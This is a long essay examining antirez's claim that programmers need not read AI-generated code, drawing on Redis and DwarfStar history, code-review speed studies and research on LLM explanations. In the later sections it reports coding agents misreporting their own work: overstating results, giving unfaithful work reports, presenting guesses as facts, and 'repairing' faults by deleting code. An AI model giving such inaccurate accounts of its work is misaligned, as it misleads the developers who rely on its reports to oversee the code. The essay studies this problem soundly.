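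One programmer objected that reviewing such a large proposal would be a nightmare, and another that reviewers could hardly influence the design after four months of work. antirez answered that he had always built Redis this way. He takes ideas from people's comments, but he thinks a single person with taste who has studied a problem for a long time will find a better solution than a group looking for a compromise. Brooks, too, would have preferred a single designer. Working this way also meant that only antirez had followed all of the code from the beginning.

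### DwarfStar

antirez told readers in May that he developed some projects mostly without looking at the code, while owning their concepts and algorithms, and that DwarfStar was one of them.

He still had a lot to learn about the models, because each one needs a slightly different series of calculations. To support DeepSeek V4 and GLM 5.2, antirez read their model cards, the descriptions that developers publish with a model, and studied how each one handles attention. He then had to steer the agent at length. To fit DeepSeek V4 Flash on a computer with 96 or 128 gigabytes of memory, he also chose to store some of its numbers in 2 bits and others in 8.

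A post of 19 May gives an example of controlling the ideas. antirez was adding a coding agent to DwarfStar and disliked the usual method of editing files, in which the LLM must repeat the old text exactly before giving the new text. This helps prevent changes to the wrong line, but a local model produces text slowly. He instead gave each line a four-character tag calculated from its contents. The LLM identifies the line it wants to edit by its position and tag. If the line has changed in the meantime, the tag doesn't match and the edit fails.

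He also considered a single tag for the whole file. It would use less text, but an edit would fail if anything in the file had changed, even far away. He decided to offer both methods and choose between them after enough use. Readers soon told him that others had already thought of the tags. He had not measured the savings, though edits seemed much faster to him. He could make these decisions, and other people could criticise them, without reading any code.

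His ideas were not always right the first time. On 25 May he discussed how to divide a large model between two computers. In the simplest arrangement, one machine calculates the first half of the model's layers and passes the result to the other. In another, called tensor parallelism, both machines work on every layer together, so they must exchange data constantly. antirez expected the connection between two Apple computers, or two of Nvidia's small DGX Spark machines, to be too slow for this. By 22 July he was listing tensor parallelism among DwarfStar's features. He does not explain what changed or how well it runs on those machines, but he had evidently revised a judgement he had made with some confidence. Such revisions take less work when an agent can build an alternative quickly.

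The evidence for DwarfStar's quality is antirez's comparison in the July essay, where he wrote that other systems "sometimes contained more errors". This is encouraging, because inference programs are hard to get right and a slightly faulty one still produces fluent text. However, he does not name the other systems, describe the comparison or count the errors. The wording also implies that DwarfStar had some errors, and that in other cases it did no better than the other systems. He knew where his own program was likely to be weak, but he also had a reason to hope for a good result.

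Adding support for a later model took far less effort. Laguna S.1, another open-weight model, came out on 21 July 2026. The next day, antirez reported that GPT 5.6 Sol had automatically added support for it to DwarfStar in about two hours. He said this went so much better than before because GPT 5.6 was more powerful and found good examples in the code for the two earlier models.

The second reason suggests that antirez's earlier study of the models was still useful. The design he had worked out for DeepSeek V4 and GLM 5.2 was now in the code, and the agent could copy it without explanation. But the Laguna work is harder to describe as controlling the ideas, because antirez does not say that he studied how Laguna works. On that branch he may have been closer to vibe coding than he had been with the other two models. He seems to have been suitably cautious about the result, since he proposed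 publishing it as a separate branch, where people could try it and help decide whether it belonged in the main program.

DwarfStar supports many kinds of graphics hardware, several models and several ways of running them. Antirez admitted that testing every combination is complicated, and he did not claim to have tested them all thoroughly. He would rather support fewer features very well and let users' own agents extend them. That may suit DwarfStar, whose users are often programmers experimenting at home, but many companies that run Redis just want to install it and not think about it again.

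### Collina's question

Matteo Collina reasonably asked whether antirez still checked the code for Redis. Antirez said he found checking it mostly pointless, partly because he sees far worse code in Redis files by other contributors than the code he was changing. He considers those contributors good programmers, so he concludes that the difference is a matter of taste.

In May antirez had sounded quite different, calling the need to stay "fully involved" in high-quality system programming his biggest realization from the array project. He said reviewing each line of the two main files had been "key", along with the long specification. In the discussion that followed, he said he could not yet develop Redis without looking at the code. When someone asked whether AI had ever slowed him down, he said it had not, because he always had the details of the code in mind.

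Antirez went from "not yet" to "mostly pointless" in about ten weeks. He attributes the change to better models, first GPT 5.5 and then Fable and GPT 5.6 Sol. But GPT 5.5 was already out in early May, when he was answering questions about the array. He thought then that the great leap had come with GPT 5.3 and that the next two versions were only incrementally better. If GPT 5.5 made reading partly pointless, he recognised it only afterwards. Fable and GPT 5.6 are a better explanation, although he had not used them for long when he wrote the essay.

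DwarfStar probably influenced him too. He first described it in a post on 15 May, and by July it ran a second large model and, in his judgement, compared well with other programs. He had spent two months on a demanding project without reading most of its code, and nothing terrible had happened. A programmer could reasonably relax somewhat after that, but a database is different because people can lose data if it fails.

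He may also have changed his mind about what the reading was for. In May he said that it had found inefficiencies and design errors. In July he talked about clean code, which he writes so that people can read it. If only agents open the files in future, cleaning up the code loses much of its value. But that reasoning doesn't cover the inefficiencies he reported in May, which waste the user's memory or time whether or not anyone reads the code. He does not say whether the reviews of the sorted-set change were still finding such problems, or whether the newer models had stopped producing them.

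On 7 June, between the two statements, antirez wrote that automatic programming usually produces better results than decently written code but does not match the structural quality of the best handwritten software. That is good enough for most projects, but it would be a reason to keep reading and rewriting the code in Redis, where he has always aimed for the best.

Antirez's practice has changed less than his opinion. In May, when he expected programmers in general to end up in a role like Linus Torvalds's, he was already leaving DwarfStar's code mostly unread. In July he was still reading the code for Redis, though he no longer thought he needed to.

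### What happened to the code afterwards

Redis added the array type in version 8.8, released in May 2026. The release notes credit the type to antirez and list no fixes to it between the first release candidate, a nearly finished version for testing, and the final release (Redis, 2026). The notes for version 8.10, released that July, list dozens of fixes, none of which names an array command (Redis, 2026).

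Releasebot's *Redis Open Source Updates & Release Notes* (2026) lists a fix to the command ARLASTITEMS in the first release candidate of version 8.12, dated 29 October. Programs that treat an array as a fixed-size log use this command to get the newest entries, which Redis finds by counting back from the latest position. Before the fix, the command could leave out elements that came after a gap in the array, so a program could get an incomplete list. The description doesn't mention Redis reporting an error when this happened.

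Gaps are one of the main reasons for having the array, so this was not an unusual case. The fault got past the specification, antirez's reading, the tests, and the agent that had simulated days of use. It may have been a slip in the code, or the specification may have left "last items" undefined when some positions are empty. Someone who had asked an agent to explain the command might have spotted an omission in the specification. It isn't clear from the notes which kind of mistake it was or who discovered it.

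One correction in about half a year is a good record for some 4,000 lines of new C. Over a similar period, the 8.8 and 8.10 notes list four fixes for vector sets, antirez's previous data type, including fixes for crashes and a possible buffer overflow, in which a program writes past the end of the memory reserved for it. antirez had started the core of vector sets from an empty file in an ordinary text editor, with LLMs helping to review it. Careful writing by hand had not kept such faults out. But the comparison doesn't show that the AI-written type is better, because vector sets are older and more people may have used them or searched them for security holes.

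Six months is also a short time for finding rare faults in a database. Version 8.8 had another fault, in listpacks, the compact format Redis uses to store small collections. If an entry had an encoded length of exactly 16,383 bytes, or one of two larger sizes, other versions of Redis could not read it. Releasebot dates the fix to 4 December, about seven months after the release. The fault seems to have come from an earlier attempt to fix an off-by-one error in the same format. The array may contain an equally rare fault that no user has encountered yet.

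The sorted-set change took longer than antirez expected, and nine days after the essay he warned that Redis might never accept it. Redis 8.12.0, released on 22 November, substantially reduces the memory used by large sorted sets. It replaces the skip list with a B+ tree, which packs many items into each block of memory and so needs fewer pointers. This is probably the work antirez described, since the purpose and timing fit, but the release notes don't name the author, and someone else may have written or finished it.

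Redis's developers fixed at least two faults in the new structure before the final release. If a user restored a sorted set with certain safety checks turned off, the same member could end up in it twice. The other fault left an index larger than necessary after Redis converted a set to the new form. This slowed down one command and wasted memory, which the feature was meant to save, but every answer was still correct. It sounds like the kind of inefficiency that antirez had found in the array by reading the code.

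If the change is his, he missed both faults when he read it, and so did Fable and GPT 5.6 in any reviews they did before the release candidate. He had predicted that the two models would find many more errors than he would. That may well be right, but it can't be checked from the published record. He gave no count for either side in his posts in the two weeks after the essay, and the release notes don't show whether a person, a test or an LLM caught the two faults.

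Neither Redis case can show that programmers may safely stop reading AI-written code, because antirez read the array's code and said he would read the sorted-set change too. If anything, the array's good record supports the laborious method he used in the spring, which combined a long specification, heavy testing and a full reading of the code. Nobody can tell from the outcome how much the reading contributed. To find out, he would have had to keep the version from before the reading and see which flaws the tests, the LLMs or the users would have found anyway.

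DwarfStar is the project where antirez follows his own advice, and the evidence for how well it works is his own comparison with other programs. The project shows that an expert can build something useful and apparently competitive this way in a difficult field. A mistake in DwarfStar usually gives its user a worse or slower answer. antirez has not yet taken the same risk with the data other people keep in Redis.

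## First argument: there is too much code to read and the time has better uses

Two of antirez's three reasons for not reading code are about time, and together they make one argument. He argues that a programmer with a coding agent can produce about 5,000 lines a day, which is more than anyone can review. Every hour of reading also leaves an hour less for the software's direction, new ideas and QA, which he considers more valuable.

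### How fast people can read code

The second premise is the easiest to check, because companies have measured the speed of code inspection since the 1970s. At IBM, M. E. Fagan developed a formal method in which about four people each study the code alone and then go through it together in a meeting. In *Design and code inspections to reduce errors in program development* (1976), he gave cautious rates for systems programming, such as operating systems, of 125 lines an hour for preparation and 150 for the meeting. Inspections of business software went faster. A team at the insurer Aetna prepared at 709 lines an hour and inspected at 539. Fagan advised against sessions longer than two hours, because most teams found fewer errors after that, but he thought two sessions a day were acceptable.

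A larger set of figures comes from Cisco, where 50 developers reviewed every change to a conferencing product for ten months. Smart Bear Software, which sells the review tool they used, analysed 2,500 of these reviews, covering 3.2 million lines. Its summary, CM Crossroads' *largest case study code reviews ever*, recommends reading at most 200 to 400 lines at once, no faster than 400 to 500 lines an hour, and for no longer than 60 to 90 minutes. Reviewers found far fewer faults per thousand lines when they read more than 200 lines at once. Smart Bear concluded that reviewers going faster than 1,000 lines an hour were probably not looking at the code at all. Conley's blog post about the study adds that people who read faster than 450 lines an hour found fewer faults per line than average in 87% of cases.

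Smart Bear counted the faults that reviewers found but could not know how many they missed. Perhaps people hurried through simple code that had little wrong with it. Kemerer and Paulk (2009) dealt with part of this problem in *The Impact of Design and Code Reviews on Software Quality*, using records from the Personal Software Process, in which programmers log their own working time and faults. Reading speed still made a significant difference after they allowed for the programmers' ability and other factors. At 200 lines an hour or less, people who reviewed their own code found more than half of its faults.

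The table applies these rates to antirez's 5,000 lines. Fagan's hours are for each member of the team and include the preparation.

| Source of the rate | Lines per hour | Hours for 5,000 lines |
|---|---|---|
| Fagan, systems programs | 125, then 150 | 73 |
| Kemerer and Paulk | 200 | 25 |
| Fagan, Aetna program | 709, then 539 | 16 |
| CM Crossroads, upper size limit read in one hour | 400 | 12.5 |

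Even at 400 lines an hour, one day's output takes more than a day and a half to read. A person who also kept to Fagan's four hours a day would read 1,600 lines a day, or 600 at his rate for systems code.

All these people were reading code written by humans, without an LLM to explain the difficult parts, so a programmer today may be faster. In the Hacker News discussion of Redis arrays, Simon Willison said that he could write a couple of hundred lines of finished code a day, but productively review a couple of thousand. Another commenter found this implausible, because it meant that the core of the array would have taken only a couple of days to review. The published rates roughly support Willison's figure, since at those rates the core would take two to three working days of solid reading. But even at Willison's rate, a programmer would read less than half of the code that antirez says an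 agent can produce.

### Which projects have too much code

The premise about reading is therefore sound if the programmer generates 5,000 lines a day. Agents are fast enough for that. The one that wrote antirez's Z80 emulator produced 1,200 lines in less than half an hour, so it would pass 5,000 in about two hours. Reading those 1,200 lines properly would take three to six hours.

The core of the Redis array also came to about 5,000 lines, so it would take the same 12.5 to 25 hours to read, but antirez spent four months on it. Four months of full-time work is about 690 hours, and reading the code would take between 2% and 4% of that time. Even at Fagan's slowest rate, it would take about a tenth. His actual share was higher, because he sometimes worked part-time and rewrote many modules as he read.

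One programmer on Hacker News thought reviewers must read all 22,000 lines of the proposal. That would take 55 to 110 hours. An author who spreads the reading over four months may manage it, but it can be too much for a colleague who receives all the code at once.

The array also raises a problem for antirez's position. He needed more than a month to settle the ideas in the core's 5,000 lines. Someone who accepts 5,000 lines every day accepts ideas much faster than he did, and may lose control of them well before reading the code becomes impossible. The argument works best for code with few new ideas per line, such as tests or support for one more kind of graphics card.

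### What has happened to pull requests

Most teams are nowhere near 5,000 lines per person per day. The best broad figures come from the *AI Engineering Report 2026* by Faros, which sells software for measuring engineering work. The report covers 22,000 developers over two years and compares each team's two quarters of lowest AI use with its two quarters of highest use. In the high-use quarters, the average pull request was 51% larger and each developer merged 16% more of them. If the merged pull requests were of average size, each developer merged about 75% more changed lines. This is a real burden for reviewers, but the increase is far smaller than the jump from a couple of hundred lines a day to 5,000.

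*8 million pull requests reveal where engineering productivity breaks down* (Pearson, 2026) gives figures from LinearB, which sells productivity analytics and AI code review. A quarter of the pull requests that developers wrote with substantial help from AI had more than about 400 lines, the most that Smart Bear thought anyone should review at once. A quarter of those written without AI had more than 157 lines, and a quarter of those that agents created by themselves had more than about 290.

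Reviewers have become slower to respond. LinearB found that AI-generated pull requests waited more than 16 hours on average before anyone picked them up, compared with about 200 minutes for others. In the Faros data, the median wait for a first review rose by 157% and the median time in review by 441%. Maintainers of PyTorch, a widely used open-source machine learning library, described the same problem in *PR Count increase as of May 2026* (2026). They were getting many more pull requests from both regular and new contributors but not merging correspondingly more. The post suggests that many were of low quality, and says that a shortage of reviewing had already been holding the project back.

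Faros and LinearB both sell products for the problems they describe, so their findings call for some caution. Their comparisons are also loose, because a lot besides AI can change in a team over two years, and people may give AI different tasks from the ones they do themselves. But PyTorch's maintainers had nothing to sell, and academic researchers have found longer waits too. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed agents' pull requests on GitHub in 2025. Their median time to submit a review rose from 3.9 hours in the earlier half of their reviews to 13.5 hours in the later half.

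It is harder to tell how much code people now merge unread. Faros reports a 31% increase in pull requests merged without any review by a person or an AI, but does not give the share it started from. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite trend in public GitHub projects, where the share of merged agent pull requests that no human had reviewed fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to near the human level of about 14% by early 2026. Both results can be right, because Faros studied companies where people still open more than 99% of pull requests, although AI may have written the code, while Agarwal and colleagues studied pull requests written by agents.

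The Carnegie Mellon figures also depend on who counts as a reviewer. In 40% of agent pull requests, only the developer who had started the agent examined the result, while in 21.5% of human pull requests, only the author did. Agents' code gets more independent review than people's code if that developer counts as an independent reviewer, but less if the developer counts as the author.

A review can also be very short. In the data behind *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (2026), 57.7% of the merged agent pull requests were merged within six minutes of being created. At 400 lines an hour, a reviewer can read 40 lines in that time. Some developers had probably read the code on their own machines before opening the pull request, but GitHub keeps no record of that.

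Yu and colleagues found signs that people also read less carefully as they get used to agents. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in reviewers' earlier reviews to 36.8% in their later ones, and comments on particular lines fell by 22% between the first and last tenth of their reviews. A follow-up, *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026), found that the size of the pull requests did not explain the rise in approvals. Better code might explain it, since the agents improved during those months and Yu and colleagues did not measure code quality. If so, the reviewers were gradually doing what antirez recommends. But they may have stopped looking closely without putting anything in its place.

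### Produce less, split it up, or read only some of it

Programmers choose to generate 5,000 lines, so one obvious answer is to generate less code. antirez should have some sympathy for this, having complained in an earlier post that programmers were destroying software by no longer taking complexity into account when they added features. LLMs make this habit worse if nobody restrains them. According to Pearson, up to about 37% of the code in most pull requests written without AI reworks existing code, while AI-assisted pull requests contain almost no such rework. Faros found that the ratio of deleted to added lines rose by 861% with heavy AI use, but admits that this could mean either waste or the overdue removal of old code.

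antirez thinks the volume would be too great even if LLMs wrote concisely, and some useful software is simply large. A programmer who refused to generate more than he could read would have to leave out some of the models and hardware that DwarfStar supports. But it depends on what the programmer is trying to build. In his post about Linus Torvalds, antirez himself mentions Richard Hipp, the creator of the database SQLite, who kept his code base very small and went on writing code for a very long time. Torvalds had to stop because Linux was going to outgrow what one person could implement. A project like Hipp's may never produce more code than its author can read.

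Others recommend splitting large changes into small ones, as Baolin and Harvey do in *Balancing AI tensions*, written for DORA, Google's research programme on software delivery. Studies of agents' pull requests give this advice some support. *AgenticFlict* (2026) found that larger agent pull requests more often conflict with other people's changes, and *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review* (2026) found that maintainers are less likely to merge larger ones. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) cites another analysis, which found that larger pull requests were merged less often for every agent it covered.

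Splitting a large change into smaller pull requests probably helps people read it better, if Smart Bear was right about the limit of 200 to 400 lines, but twenty-five pull requests of 200 lines still take 12.5 to 25 hours to read. Splitting can also hide the design, which is what antirez most wants people to judge. One Hacker News commenter preferred the array as a single large proposal because flaws and gaps are easier to see with everything in view.

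Reading only the risky parts is the most useful of these answers because it reduces the amount of code to read. If a fifth of the 5,000 lines could lose data or let an attacker in, reading those 1,000 lines would take 2.5 to 5 hours, which is still a large part of the day but possible. antirez did something similar with the array when he concentrated on its two main files rather than all 22,000 lines.

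Selective reading depends on knowing where the risk is. A programmer who sorted functions by apparent danger might have skipped all the small faults behind the OpenBSD bug. People who know the design well can judge the risk better, but they are the people antirez tells not to read the code. Selective reading is consistent with his thesis, but it conflicts with his remark that nobody should look at the sorted-set code any more, because a change to how a database stores its data is among the first things a selective reader would check.

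### Whether the time is worth more elsewhere

antirez may well be right that thinking about the software's direction is the most important part of the job, but this doesn't show that a programmer should give it every available hour. What counts is the value of the next hour. Someone who has spent no time on QA this week would probably gain more from an hour of it than from an hour of reading. Someone who has tested all week and read nothing might gain more from opening the most delicate file. On a project like the array, where reading takes a few percent of the time, giving it up would leave little extra for anything else.

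The premise also leaves out the time that reading saves. Fagan found that inspections saved more time than they took, because errors were 10 to 100 times cheaper to repair early than late. Programmers in his IBM sample were 23% more productive at coding, even with inspection time included. At Aetna, two programmers needed 46.5 days for a program that the company's software had estimated would take 62. An agent can now make many of the repairs in minutes, so the saving is probably smaller. But someone still has to notice and trace the fault, and a late repair does not help users who have already lost data.

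The same IBM study partly supports antirez's priorities. For every thousand lines of code, inspecting the design saved 94 hours of programmers' time, but inspecting the code afterwards still saved another 51. IBM's designs were also very detailed, with each statement corresponding to between three and ten instructions of code, so they were much closer to the program than the explanations antirez asks his agents for.

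There is little evidence about what programmers do with the time they save. Baolin and Harvey analysed 1,110 written answers from software engineers at Google, which sells AI coding tools. Some engineers said that AI let them concentrate on high-level logic and architecture, but the time they saved on writing often went into checking what the AI had written. One engineer reported spending less time writing code and more time "babysitting the AI". This supports the premise that reading takes time from other work, but because these engineers were still checking the code, we can't tell from their answers what they would do with the time if they stopped.

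The Faros figures are less encouraging. With heavy AI use, completed tasks that involved code rose by 210% per team, while completed tasks of all kinds, including research, design and documentation, rose by 34% per developer. The first figure is per team and the second per developer, so the comparison is inexact, but it suggests that teams used much of their new capacity to produce more code. Bugs per developer rose by 54%, which would be surprising if most of the saved time had gone into QA. Each developer also completed 66% more large features, so at least some of the extra code was probably useful.

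Filestage has had a better experience. In *Writing code by hand is over, forever*, Capella Sánchez (2026) reports that his team there went from about 200 to 300 merged pull requests a month without an increase in bug reports. He gives much of the credit to automatic checks, including tests that run every line of the program. Antirez would want that investment in testing, but Capella Sánchez had not yet decided whether the checks and an AI's approval were enough to merge a change.

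antirez thinks he could have built a simpler array in the same four months without AI. He put the time he saved into the design and the stress tests, and still read the code. He could do this because he sets his own priorities and had no shortage of ideas to try. A programmer whose manager counts finished tasks may stop reading and simply get more tasks.

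## Second argument: a design can be checked by asking for it in words

Programmers who stop reading code still need a way to find out how it works. antirez tells them to ask the agent. This makes sense if, as he believes, LLMs are weaker at large-scale design than at writing individual functions.

Asking for an explanation is faster than reading the code. Thirty explanations of 400 words each take about an hour to read, while 5,000 lines of code take more than twelve hours. But an explanation helps only if it matches the code, and a programmer who never opens the files can't check that directly.

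### Good lines, weaker structure

*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when agents keep extending their own programs. It gave 15 models 36 problems, divided into 196 steps. At each step the agent received a new requirement and the code it had written so far, but not its earlier conversation. In one problem the agent had to build a search tool for Python files and later extend it to other languages, such as JavaScript, Go and Rust. An agent that ties the first version closely to Python has to rewrite much of it later.

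Orlanski and colleagues called a program eroded if most of its complexity sat in a few overgrown functions. They weighted each function by multiplying the number of independent paths through it by the square root of its length in lines. Erosion is the share of the total weight in functions with more than ten paths. For example, if a program has one function with 20 paths and 100 lines, which weighs 200, and twenty functions with 2 paths and 25 lines, which weigh 10 each, its erosion is 50%. They also counted redundant lines, which duplicate other code or match a list of wasteful patterns.

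Erosion rose in 77% of the runs and redundancy in 75.5%. Duplication grew by 96%, while the wasteful patterns hardly became more common. This fits antirez's distinction quite well, because the individual lines stayed about as good as before while the program's organisation got worse.

| Code | Erosion | Redundant lines |
|---|---|---|
| 473 open-source Python projects | 34% | 19% |
| All agents, average | 68% | 44% |
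| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76% | 48% |
| GPT 5.5 | 49% | 32% |
| GPT 5.5, with instructions to plan first | 29% | 25% |
| GPT 5.5, with instructions to avoid redundant code | 21% | 21% |

The last row supports antirez's belief that the wordiness of LLM code comes mostly from poor instructions. With a suitable prompt, GPT 5.5 wrote code that was less eroded than the average human project and about as concise, though the comparison is rough because the human projects were much larger. However, GPT 5.5 passed every test at only 9.2% of the steps with the prompt, compared with 14.8% without it. In most cases the prompt also made the code start out better, but it still got worse at about the same rate.

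These agents worked alone, which is closer to vibe coding than to what antirez recommends. Results from real projects, where people usually have some say in the design, are less alarming. Ghimire and Damian (2026), in *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?*, cite a study of Java projects that found no change in the number of structural flaws after the projects adopted agents. They also checked 7,480 commits (recorded changes to a code base) against rules about which parts of a program may use which others. Five of the 1,728 commits with visible traces of an agent broke a rule, as did nine of the other 5,752. Violations were rare in both groups, and although the agents' rate was higher, fourteen cases are far too few to show a real difference.

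Choosing a good design seems harder for agents than following one. *ArchEval v0.5* (2026) describes an agent that had to invent a rule for what a processor's cache, its small fast memory, should discard when full. The agent's rule kept to a strict limit on extra storage but performed worse than the old rule of discarding whatever has gone unused longest. This was a hardware problem, so it is only indirect evidence about software, but it is consistent with antirez's advice to tell the LLM which design to use.

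His premise about local and large-scale quality therefore holds up reasonably well, but that doesn't make asking the best way to find design faults. In one *SlopCodeBench* problem, Opus 4.7 let a program's main function grow from 38 lines to 240. Seven options each had their own pair of nearly identical branches, where one shared helper function would have done. Asked how the program handled its options, the agent could have truthfully answered that the main function goes through them one at a time. Anyone who opened the file would have noticed the repetition within seconds, and a tool that measures duplication would have found it without anyone reading or asking.

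### How well explanations match the code

OpenAI's Codex model explained code correctly 67.2% of the time in one of the earliest evaluations, cited in *Exploring the Value of Diverse LLM Explanations in Introductory Programming* (2026). Models now get similar scores on much harder questions. *RepoProbe* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses 500 questions that developers had asked about 50 open-source projects, averaging about 380,000 lines of code each. Twenty models answered them using a coding agent's file-search tools. Another LLM marked each answer against a checklist of facts from the reply the developers had accepted.

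The best model, GPT-5.2, got 62.7% of the points and answered 26% of the questions perfectly. It scored 84.7% for clarity but only 60.3% for the facts, and every other model also scored higher for clarity than for facts. Programmers who judge an explanation by how sensible it sounds will therefore trust it too much. But the models did slightly better on questions about a project's architecture than on questions about implementation details. They may be weaker at designing large programs than at writing functions, but they don't seem to be worse at explaining a program's design than its details.

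A lost point in RepoProbe can mean that the model left something out, so the scores don't show how often it said something false. But an omission alone can hide a fault. All the models are also older than Fable and GPT 5.6, which antirez was using in July.

Familiar projects may overstate how well an LLM can answer questions about code. *Beyond Code Snippets* (2026) tested models on 1,318 questions about 134 Java projects and attributed much of their success to memory of their training data. Accuracy fell sharply on questions posted after training ended. An LLM has probably seen a great deal about Redis, but it has to answer questions about a program started last week from the files alone.

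Models can stay close to a source when they have its text in context. In *From Issues to Insights* (2026), the best systems retrieved records from the project's issue tracker before explaining how the software behaved, and more than 90% of what they produced was faithful to those records. The records were not code, but the result suggests that it is sensible to make the agent reread the relevant files before it answers. The agent still has to find the right files. *DeepRepoQA* (2026) describes an agent that had to explain why a code generator handled one category of functions before the others. It kept trying similar searches and never found the function that set the order.

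An agent that has just written the code does not have to search for it, but it may describe what it meant to do instead of what it did. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) compared 435 reports by agents with the records of the work and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37% of them. Some of these claims were trivial, such as a wrong file count.

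They also studied 339 claims that agents admitted were wrong or unsupported after users challenged them. In 69% of them, the agent had overstated what its work achieved. One agent raised a search limit from 100 results to 20,000 and told the user to search again to see everything. The agent had made the edit but was wrong about its effect, because the search page still requested only 100 results each time.

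*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined 20,574 sessions from September 2024 to April 2026. It identified 16,118 episodes in which a developer objected to something the agent had done, and in 22.6% of these the agent had reported its own work inaccurately. That share grew over time while the overall rate of such episodes fell, so false reports may not have become more common, since other kinds of mistake may have declined faster. The true number of false reports must be higher than the number recorded, because developers can only object to the ones they notice.

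Most of this evidence comes from models that antirez had already stopped using, and the laboratories report better results for newer ones. According to the agency Digital Applied (2026), the document that Anthropic (2026) published with Fable 5 gives a rate of 4.6% for dishonest summaries of code, compared with 65.2% for the earlier Sonnet 4.6. The 65.2% rate suggests that the test encouraged dishonesty, so neither number is a reliable guide to everyday error rates, but the improvement is very large. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, released in September, reports that the model is less likely than earlier ones to claim falsely that it has finished a task. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as GPT 5.6 Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks. Those flags cover other kinds of misbehaviour as well as false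 reports.

The improvement has not removed the problem. *Mythos 5 Failure Log* (2026) summarises Anthropic's review of 886 of its own sessions with Mythos 5, which is the same model as Fable 5 with fewer safeguards. The failures included skipping checks that would have taken almost no effort and presenting guesses as facts. antirez had good reason to trust explanations more in July than in January, but not to stop checking them.

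### A cache that exceeds its limit

Suppose an agent has written a cache that keeps an online shop's finished web pages in memory, so that the shop doesn't have to rebuild them for every visitor. The programmer asks how the cache limits its memory use. The agent answers that the cache holds at most 10,000 pages, and that once it is full, each new page replaces the one that has gone unused longest.

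A programmer who controls the ideas can find a mistake in this answer. Limiting the number of pages doesn't limit memory unless the pages have a maximum size. At 20 kilobytes each, 10,000 pages take about 200 megabytes, but a single page could be much larger. The programmer tells the agent to refuse pages above 20 kilobytes. This is antirez's method at its best, since the programmer corrects the design in a minute without reading any code.

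The design is now sound. Apart from the new check on size, the code looks like this:

```python
def put(address, page):
    pages[address] = page
    if len(pages) > 10_000:
        remove_longest_unused()

def load_many(new_pages):
    for address, page in new_pages:
        pages[address] = page
```

The first function works as the agent described. The second, which the shop uses after updating its catalogue, never checks the limit. If it loads 50,000 pages into an empty cache, they take up to a gigabyte instead of 200 megabytes. The cache doesn't shrink afterwards, because `put` removes only one page each time it runs. The agent described the normal case accurately but left out the exception, so the programmer approves a program that may run out of memory.

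Yang, He and colleagues found a real case much like this. An agent reported that a list of saved sessions now left out those belonging to the main version of a project. The agent had written the filter, and its tests passed. But under one condition the program returned early without collecting the information the filter needed, so the filter removed nothing.

The programmer could ask an agent that has not seen the first answer to list every place where the program adds a page and explain what enforces the limit there. This is better than asking again how the cache works, because the agent has to look for exceptions. Yang, He and colleagues have some evidence that the wording matters. When they asked GPT-6 Astra to find unfaithful claims in reports, it caught 60% of them. A version that checked specific things, such as which conditions the work covered, caught 87% and raised fewer false alarms.

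A prediction is harder to get wrong by accident. The programmer asks how many pages the cache will hold after loading 50,000 and adding one more. Under the described design, the answer is 10,000, but the real program holds 50,000, so it doesn't follow that design. The programmer needs to run the real program and look at the actual number. One agent in the same study tested a plugin with a stand-in for the service it needed and told the user that the plugin should start normally, but it hung as soon as the user tried it. A prediction also covers only the case that someone thought of, so a programmer who had forgotten about bulk loading might not have asked this question.

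Reading a single function can help if the programmer picks the right one. Reading `put` would only have confirmed the false impression. If one function in twenty breaks the design, a programmer who picks one at random has a 5% chance of finding it. The programmer would do better to ask the agent which functions add pages and then read those. This technically goes against antirez's advice, but here it means reading only seven lines.

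Any of these checks could have led the programmer to reject the cache, while the general question led to approval. Once somebody notices a false claim, sorting it out is usually quick. In the cases Yang, He and colleagues followed, it took a median of about six minutes of recorded agent time and three more messages from the user. These figures exclude the time people spent thinking between messages, and they cover only claims that somebody challenged.

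The programmer should also check the repair, since an agent could remove the fault by deleting `load_many`. *Fixed or Deleted?* (2026) studied this kind of false repair in code that broke a project's rules. A mid-size model given an outside checker's findings and a check for deletions repaired twice as many cases as the largest model working alone, at about a fifth of the cost. Agents working alone also usually made edits when asked to review a change with nothing wrong in it, so it is a good idea to tell an agent to explain the code without changing it.

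### Keeping the design in a file

antirez's proposed DESIGN.md would save programmers from asking the same questions every time. For the cache, it might give the limits on the number and size of pages, explain why the shop chose them, and state that all code must add pages through `put`. Someone who later wanted to speed up the catalogue update would read this first. They would then know to ask whether bulk loading respects the limit, and they could tell an agent exactly what to preserve.

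The file could also make a mistake last longer. antirez wants LLMs to write the file, so an incomplete explanation could go straight into it. A later programmer might check the agent's answer against the file and be reassured when the two agree, although both came from the same misunderstanding.

Nobody seems to have measured how accurate files like DESIGN.md are, but many projects keep similar files, such as CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md, with instructions for agents and often a description of the project's architecture. Ghimire and Damian checked these files in 3,346 open-source projects and estimated that about 98% of the references to files and folders were correct. Some references became outdated when the code moved, usually within a month or so, but developers or their agents corrected 61% of those, mostly in the same commit that moved the code. The rest tended to stay wrong. The study followed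 each reference for a median of only 1.7 months, so it can't show how the files age over several years.

Rules about the design were much less reliable. Of 184 rules about which parts of a program could use which others, at least 33 were false on the day someone wrote them, and nearly all of those stayed false. In most cases the code that broke the rule was older than the file. One project told agents not to use a certain library in its business code, which already used it in 107 places. The developers were often describing the program they wanted. That can be useful, but an agent that reads such a rule and then sees 107 exceptions gets contradictory guidance.

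A DESIGN.md file should therefore separate what the program does now from what its developers intend, and list the known exceptions. Developers can also turn some rules into automatic checks. *ContextCov* (2026) does this with agent instruction files. It can map which parts of a program depend on which and report forbidden connections. It asks an LLM to check rules that need judgement, such as a ban on one component reaching directly into another's stored data, which an agent might do just to finish its task. In the shop, a check could report any function other than `put` that adds a page to the cache.

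A simpler way to keep the file current is to have an agent rewrite it from the code after every change. This works for the description of how the program operates. It works less well for the reasons behind the design, which the code may not contain, and for the rules, which the agent might change to fit code that breaks them. People would have to write those parts, or at least approve every change to them.

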